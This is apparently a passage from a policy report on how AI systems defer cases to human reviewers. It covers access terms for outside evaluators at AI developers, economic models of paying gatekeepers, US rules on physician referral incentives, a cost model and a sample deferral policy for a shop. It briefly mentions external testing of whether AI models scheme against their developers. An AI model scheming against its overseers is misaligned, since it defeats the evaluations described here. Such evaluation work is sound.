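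The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public knows what METR concluded, but METR couldn't show most of its best evidence, so the public has to trust its judgement of that evidence.

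OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks of access and takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access. It can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety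 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, has somewhat different terms. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of their work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the other terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report that.

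The rule on employees would seriously hinder a deferral audit. At U.S. Bank, much of the best evidence came from employees' memos. If a call centre worker told an auditor that managers had instructed the team to stop taking handovers, the auditor would need either the company's permission to publish that or other proof, such as a message or a change in the queue settings.

These arrangements deal with dangerous behaviour by advanced models and with how quickly AI speeds up AI research. They apply to the companies that develop the models, and nobody designed them for deferral audits. A deferral auditor mostly needs access to the deployer, which holds the case records and employs the reviewers. The auditor also needs staffing plans, waiting times and the targets set for managers and reviewers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues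 that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. This is certainly true of deferral, because a 90% threshold has no effect if the queue for human review is closed.

The reasons for secrecy are also different in a deferral audit. Anthropic can redact customer data, among other things, and a deferral auditor should also remove names and conversations from a public report. But counts of errors by confidence band identify nobody and would not help a competitor build a better model. They might help it win customers, which the deployer would dislike, but that is not a good reason to allow redaction. Publishing the exact threshold is harder to justify. A fraudster who knew that the shop's AI reviewed every refund above $150 could ask for $149, so an auditor might report that limit only to the regulator and publish the error rates on either side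 of it.

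## Contracts, liability and a written deferral policy

An audit can show that a deployer's AI keeps too many cases, but the deployer also needs a reason to fix this, which contracts and liability can provide. Economists have worked out how several ways of paying a gatekeeper affect referrals, and their results also suggest how a remedy for AI could go wrong.

### What theory says about paying a gatekeeper

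Gatekeepers often have to decide how much to find out before referring someone. *Health Service Gatekeepers* (Malcomson, 2003) models a doctor who knows how much a patient would benefit from seeing a specialist but has only a rough idea of what the treatment would cost. With more effort, the doctor may learn the actual cost. The insurer sees whether the doctor refers the patient and what the treatment costs, but cannot verify the benefit or the doctor's effort.

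Suppose the benefit is worth $100 and the treatment will cost either $40 or $120, with equal probability. Referring every such patient produces an average gain of $20. If the doctor checks the cost first and refers only the $40 cases, the average gain is $30, so checking is worthwhile if it costs less than $10. A doctor who earns the same either way has no reason to check. A doctor who pays for specialists out of a fixed fee saves $120 half the time by checking, or $60 on average, and would check even if it cost $50. That incentive is too strong, because the doctor counts the savings but not the benefit the patient loses. Deducting $20 from the doctor's pay for a $120 referral, and nothing for a $40 one, would be about right.

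No deduction helps when the doctor's first impression is against a referral. Suppose the treatment is equally likely to cost $80 or $160. The average of $120 exceeds the benefit, so the doctor can justify refusing. Investigating would show that half of these patients should see a specialist, but a doctor who earns less by referring gains nothing from learning this, so the incentive to investigate is too weak.

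When an AI vendor is paid per resolution and its AI has plausible grounds to refuse a refund, looking up another record costs the vendor money and may lose it the fee. A deployer that wants the AI to make such checks has to require them or pay for them separately.

In Malcomson's model, patients can ask for a second opinion at the insurer's expense. The first doctor loses money if the second one disagrees, and this threat alone prevents unjustified refusals. The result assumes that patients know their symptoms and the likely benefit of treatment as well as the doctor does. A right to reach a human protects an AI's customers in the same way, except those who believe a wrong answer from the AI. Malcomson leaves out random checks by assuming that the largest possible penalty is too small to make them worthwhile. Such checks may be more practical for AI, which can keep a complete record of its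 cases.

The incentive to pass a case on can also conflict with the incentive to work on it. *Referrals* (Garicano and Santos, 2004) studies a less skilled person who should keep the less valuable cases and pass the others to an expert. In this setting, only the person who diagnosed a case knows its value, and nobody can observe how hard anyone else works.

For example, suppose a company's AI pursues insurance claims for a 10% commission, and a lawyer charges the same rate. Either would win $500 on a small claim, but on a large claim the AI would win $20,000 and the lawyer $50,000. The company would refer the large claim for a flat fee only if the fee exceeded the $2,000 it would earn by keeping the claim. At that fee, it would refer the small claims too, because each earns it only $50. If it instead received 60% of the lawyer's commission, it would earn $3,000 by referring the large claim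 but only $30 by referring a small one, so it would keep the small claims. But the lawyer, left with 40%, would have less reason to work hard.

Garicano and Santos find that this loss of effort can stop the most valuable cases from being referred at all. A partnership, whose members agree in advance how to share cases and income, can make those referrals possible, though the less skilled partner often puts less effort into the cases they keep. A retainer that obliges the expert to accept any case on fixed terms leads to over-referral. A deployer that pays a call centre a flat monthly fee to take every handover would have a similar incentive to over-defer.

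Many contracts use the referral rate as a target. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, consider a gatekeeper who knows the difficulty of each problem and their own ability to solve it, while the employer knows neither. A bonus based only on the referral rate does not always produce the best result, and the employer may also have to pay for the number of customers served. An AI vendor has a similar advantage over a deployer if the vendor alone sees the AI's confidence in each case. A vendor with a target deferral rate of 10% can choose which 10% of cases to defer, and paying for volume as well would not reveal its choice.

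*Contracts for Healthcare Referral Services* (Adida and Bravo, 2019) examines contracts in which a family practice pays a clinic to treat the patients it refers, and the practice bears the cost of follow-up care if the treatment fails. The practice can work to prevent referrals, and the clinic can make an extra, unpaid effort to prevent failures. A fee for each treatment does not lead to the best level of effort, but a penalty for failed treatments generally can. However, the procedures where the penalty benefits the two businesses most are not always the ones where it benefits patients most.

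A shop that sends its handovers to an outside call centre could likewise deduct money from the centre's fee whenever a customer has to come back with the same problem. This only works for failures the shop finds out about, so it would miss customers who give up.

### A bank that scored its staff on transfers

Some of this theory has been tested on call centre workers. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a US bank where these workers could solve a customer's problem or transfer the customer to an expert. When customers had trouble accessing online banking, individual workers' transfer rates ranged from 3.8% to 36.9%. In April 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard that affected workers' bonuses and shifts. It encouraged them to transfer time-consuming cases quickly and resolve the short ones themselves.

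The median transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. Rates above the 85th percentile did not show the same drop. The bank had no comparison group, and these figures do not measure whether customers got better answers.

Hathaway and colleagues then ran an experiment with 273 participants, who earned money for each request they resolved. If their first attempt failed, they could try again or transfer the request and start another. Some participants had to pay for each transfer. They transferred less, as expected, but the reduction was about 14 percentage points larger than the change in their earnings could explain. The overreaction was smaller when the right choice paid much better than the wrong one.

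A charge for handovers could therefore make human staff under-defer more than the cost model predicts. The experiment does not show whether an AI agent, or a manager who sets its threshold, would overreact in the same way.

### How US health regulation limited referral incentives

In 1986, the US Congress banned prepaid health plans from paying doctors to limit care for patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. It repealed the ban in 1990, before it took effect, and called for regulation instead. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which then ran Medicare, published the resulting rule in *Requirements for Physician Incentive Plans in Prepaid Health Care Organizations* (1996).

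The current version for Medicare Advantage, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physician incentive plans*, still bans payments to withhold necessary care from a particular patient. General incentives are legal, but the rule limits how much a doctor can lose from them. A doctor is at *substantial financial risk* if more than 25% of their potential pay depends on the use or cost of referrals. For a doctor who could earn up to $200,000, the threshold is $50,000. Bonuses for quality or patient satisfaction do not count towards it.

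An insurer may exceed the limit if it makes sure the doctor has *stop-loss cover*, which is insurance against large losses. One permitted type pays 90% of referral costs above the limit. If the doctor in this example were liable for $90,000 of referral costs, the cover would pay $36,000 and the doctor would bear $54,000.

HCFA chose 25% without any data on how doctors respond to different levels of risk. The median plan held back between 10% and 20% of a doctor's pay, so HCFA set the limit above that range so that it would affect only unusual plans. Some commenters wanted HCFA to drop the rule because no published study had linked incentive plans to poor care. HCFA agreed that no study had, but replied that nobody had studied the question enough.

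The rule does not treat groups of doctors with more than 25,000 patients as at substantial risk, even if all their income depends on referrals. HCFA reasoned that costs average out over so many patients. That is a good reason not to require insurance against bad luck, but the group still saves money each time it avoids a referral. A similar exemption for AI would cover the deployers with the most customers.

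Patients can learn about these incentives only if they ask. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) entitles them to know whether the insurer uses an incentive that affects referrals, what type it is, and whether the doctor has stop-loss cover. Some commenters had wanted insurers to tell every patient at enrolment, while others considered the plans trade secrets. HCFA settled on a summary for patients and required insurers to give regulators more detail. It also applied the rule to incentives that reached doctors through intermediaries, so insurers could not evade it by using subcontractors.

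There is little evidence that the limits worked. Rosenthal, Frank and Buchannan (2002) examined a survey of 153 organisations that contracted with insurers on behalf of Californian doctors. The organisations kept most of the financial risk themselves. Only 13% of medical groups and 19% of looser associations of independent practices used bonuses or withheld pay based on costs or the use of care, and these averaged 10% of base pay. That is well below the limit, but the figures cover a single period, and typical incentives were already below 25% before the rule. HCFA expected that most plans already complied.

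Smaller incentives can also affect care, as they did at the American insurer that held back 20% of its doctors' fees, though it also paid bonuses.

### Pegram v. Herdrich

Courts have been reluctant to judge the incentives themselves. Cynthia Herdrich, the patient in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pegram et al. v. Herdrich* (2000), belonged to a health plan owned by its doctors, who shared its annual profits. One of them, Lori Pegram, found an inflamed mass in Herdrich's abdomen but made her wait eight days for an ultrasound at the plan's own facility, more than 50 miles away, instead of ordering one at a local hospital. Herdrich's appendix burst during the wait.

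A jury awarded Herdrich $35,000 for malpractice. She also argued that rewarding doctors for limiting care violated the federal law on employee benefits, which imposes a *fiduciary duty* to act solely in the interest of the plan's members. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this claim, holding that doctors' decisions that combine treatment and coverage are not fiduciary acts under that law.

The court reasoned that every such plan has to link doctors' rewards to rationing in some way. Distinguishing good plans from bad ones would require judgements about acceptable medical risk, which it thought Congress was better suited to make. Herdrich's proposed remedy, returning the profits to the plan, would have eliminated for-profit plans of this kind. The court also expected that trying to punish only decisions made purely for profit would turn every case into a malpractice case.

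The ruling concerns one American law and does not settle how courts should treat AI. But it shows that a person can win compensation for a bad decision without being able to challenge the incentive behind it. Malpractice law also relies on a doctor's professional duty, which an AI system lacks. Limits on AI deployers' incentives may therefore have to come from legislation or contracts.

### Four remedies in the cost model

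In the cost model, the deployer keeps a case when

*p* ≥ 1 − (*r* + *c* + *b*·*e*·*H*) / (*a*·*H*).

As before, *r* is the fee for keeping a case, *c* the $6 cost of a review, *e* the 2% human error rate and *H* the $200 harm from an error. The deployer's share of that harm is *a* for AI errors and *b* for human errors. The best threshold is 0.95.

| Remedy | Change in the model | Deployer's threshold | Possible new distortion |
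|---|---|---|---|
| The same fee whether or not the AI defers | *r* falls from $0.99 to 0 | 0.84 → 0.86 | The AI defers without looking into the case |
| A charge for errors discovered later | *a* and *b* rise from 0.25 to 1 | 0.86 → 0.95 | The deployer hides errors or avoids risky customers |
| Liability that continues after a handover | *b* rises from 0 to 1, with *a* already at 1 | 0.97 → 0.95 | An outside reviewer takes less care |
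| A minimum number of reviewers | *c* falls from $6 to 0 while reviewers are free | 0.86 → 0.98 | Reviewers get easy cases to fill their time |

In the example with 10,000 cases, equal pay sends another 1,000 cases to humans and cuts the total cost from $84,000 to $64,000. But it also removes the vendor's reward for solving difficult cases, and the vendor can save on computing by deferring them immediately. Kifmann and Griebenow show in *Diagnostics and Treatment* that the best contract for family doctors can include extra pay for treating a patient without a referral. A deployer could combine equal pay with a bonus for accuracy on an audited sample, which would reward effort without rewarding low deferral.

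A charge for errors has to be large, because auditors find only some of them. The deployer in the example already bears $50 of the harm from each error, so the charge has to add an average of $150. If auditors check one case in ten, the charge should be $1,500 for each error they find. Checking 1,000 of the 10,000 cases at $10 each costs $10,000. Together, equal pay and the charge reduce the total cost from $84,000 to $52,000, so the checks pay for themselves. Checking one case in a hundred would be cheaper, but would require a charge of $15,000, which a small company might be unable to pay.

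The charge should apply to human errors as well. If it covers only AI errors, the deployer can avoid it by deferring, which raises the threshold to 0.965, slightly too high. The charge may also lead deployers to turn away customers whose cases are likely to go wrong, as New York's report cards led heart surgeons to turn away high-risk patients.

Continuing liability stops a deployer from escaping blame by handing a case to a human, but it can backfire if the deployer bears little of the harm from AI errors. With *a* at 0.25, raising *b* from 0.25 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.86 to 0.80, because the deployer bears more of the harm from human errors but no more of the harm from AI errors. The two shares have to rise together. If an outside call centre does the reviews, a penalty like the one Adida and Bravo propose could give the centre a reason to take care.

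Continuing liability is also not enough for AI agents that ask their users for permission. The developer doesn't pay for the user's time, so it would still choose a threshold of 0.98, and the agent would interrupt too often.

Under a minimum staffing duty, the deployer has to pay its reviewers whether or not they are busy, so another review costs it nothing until the team is fully occupied. But the deployer might hire cheap, careless reviewers, which would raise *e*. A duty set in minutes per case would be harder to evade than one set in number of employees, though neither guarantees that reviewers are skilled.

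The nearest evidence comes from a maternity unit, where Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Gatekeepers at Work*, found that when midwives had more patients, they gave fewer epidurals in simpler births and referred complex births to doctors more often. U.S. Bank had too few investigators to receive its alerts, so it sent them fewer. The effect of understaffing therefore depends on which side of the handover has too few people.

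### A sample deferral policy

This proposed policy draws on evidence about doctors, banks, insurers and AI companies. No law requires it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is for a shop that receives 1,000 refund requests a day and employs two reviewers, who each have 400 minutes a day for reviews.

> **1. Tolerated error.** At most 30 of every 1,000 requests may end in a wrong decision, whether the AI or a reviewer makes it. The shop sets this limit before choosing a threshold or the number of reviewers, and records how it valued the harm to customers.

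Setting the limit first keeps the shop from fitting it to its present staff. Counting reviewers' errors also stops the shop from improving the AI's record by sending people more work than they can handle. Any threshold allows some errors, and writing it down lets others question the number. That is a reason to have a written limit, even though the shop's lawyers may object that it looks like permission to harm customers.

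> **2. Threshold and reason.** The AI settles a request only if it is at least 95% confident. The shop keeps the test results that justify this figure and repeats the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the limit on the review queue.

In the earlier example, this threshold and two reviewers let 28 errors through per 1,000 requests. The test results make it harder to disguise a staffing cap as a risk threshold, as U.S. Bank did with its scored alerts. Repeating the test also shows whether the AI follows the stated threshold. Engineers can automate most of the test, and the clause lets them change the threshold whenever new results support it, which helps if they may otherwise find the clause too rigid for software that changes every few weeks.

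> **3. Authority to change it.** Only the head of customer support may change the threshold, and the shop logs each change's date, reason and expected effect. A change that reduces deferral takes effect after five working days. A change that increases it can take effect immediately, but expires after five working days unless a test supports it.

The delay and the log make it harder to lower the threshold quietly at the end of a quarter. If a manager objects that the shop has to respond faster when the queue is full, the shop can bring in more reviewers or tell customers to expect a wait. The expiry date keeps an emergency increase in deferral from becoming permanent over-deferral. HCFA faced a similar objection and required notice only of significant changes to incentive plans. The shop could likewise exempt changes that have no measurable effect on deferral.

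> **4. Reviewer time.** Reviewers have an average of at least two minutes per request, access to the full record, and authority to overrule the AI. The shop does not penalise them for disagreeing with the AI. If the queue exceeds one day's work, the shop adds reviewers or stops using the AI for some types of request and pays those refunds automatically up to a fixed amount.

This clause addresses nominal review and hidden staff cuts. In the earlier example, a second reviewer is worth hiring at any daily cost below $480. With one reviewer, the best threshold lets 40 errors through each day, and the second reviewer prevents 12 of them, each costing $40. The automatic refunds will sometimes go to people who should not get them, but they make the shop bear the cost of understaffing instead of its customers.

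> **5. Separation from sales targets.** Nobody who sets the threshold, reviews requests or audits the results receives pay that depends on the deferral rate, the resolution rate or savings on support staff. The AI vendor receives the same fee whether or not its AI defers. These terms also bind subcontractors.

Without the last sentence, the shop could give the incentive to a call centre instead of its own employees. The clause allows ordinary profit sharing because, in a small company, the person who sets the threshold may also own the business, which makes complete separation impossible. The shop could limit pay linked to referrals to a set percentage, as the American rule for doctors does, but nobody has shown that 25%, or any other figure, is safe.

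> **6. Sampling.** Each quarter, an outside auditor draws 1,300 finished requests at random, spread across all working days. The sample includes requests settled by the AI and requests settled by reviewers. The auditor compares the list of requests with the shop's bank and call centre records.

Sampling only requests that the shop has already settled keeps the shop from preparing for the audit. At $10 per check, the sample costs $13,000 a quarter, or about 21 cents for each of the shop's 62,500 requests. A much smaller shop could not afford that. Several small shops that use the same AI and settings could share an audit, although a good average across them might hide poor results at one shop.

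> **7. Group comparisons.** The auditor compares deferral rates, waiting times and errors across customer groups, types of request and times of day, and compares the last week of each quarter with the other weeks. The shop and the auditor agree on the list of comparisons before either sees the data.

These comparisons can reveal a threshold that moves, or a queue that the shop uses to get rid of certain customers. The shop may not know its customers' age or ethnicity, and asking everyone would be intrusive. It can start with information it already has, such as language and delivery area, and the auditor can invite a sample of customers to answer further questions.

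> **8. Publication.** Each quarter, the shop publishes its deferral rate for each type of request, the share of deferred customers who reached a person, their median wait, and the error rates for the AI and the reviewers. It also states what it counts as a case and whether anyone's pay depends on deferral.

A shop that has to publish all of these figures gains little from choosing the most flattering definition of deferral. It may worry about competitors and fraudsters, so only the auditor and any regulator see the exact threshold. Publishing the figures is better than providing them on request, because a customer who doesn't know about the incentive has no reason to ask.

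> **9. Correction.** If the auditor finds more than 39 errors in the 1,300 requests, the shop publishes an explanation within a month. If the auditor finds 54 or more, the shop adds reviewer time or stops using the AI for the affected requests until a new test meets the limit. Sampling continues whatever the results.

U.S. Bank stopped its tests when they kept finding suspicious activity, and this clause forbids that. A single unlucky sample is unlikely to disrupt the business, though a manager may raise that objection. If the true error rate is 2.8%, the count will exceed 39 by chance in about 3 of every 10 quarters, so that result requires only an explanation. At the same rate, a count of 54 or more would occur less than 1% of the time, but if the true rate rose to 5%, the audit would reach that count about nine times out of ten. The shop cannot correct the problem just by raising the threshold,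 because with the same two reviewers, deferring every request would catch 32 errors a day instead of 48.
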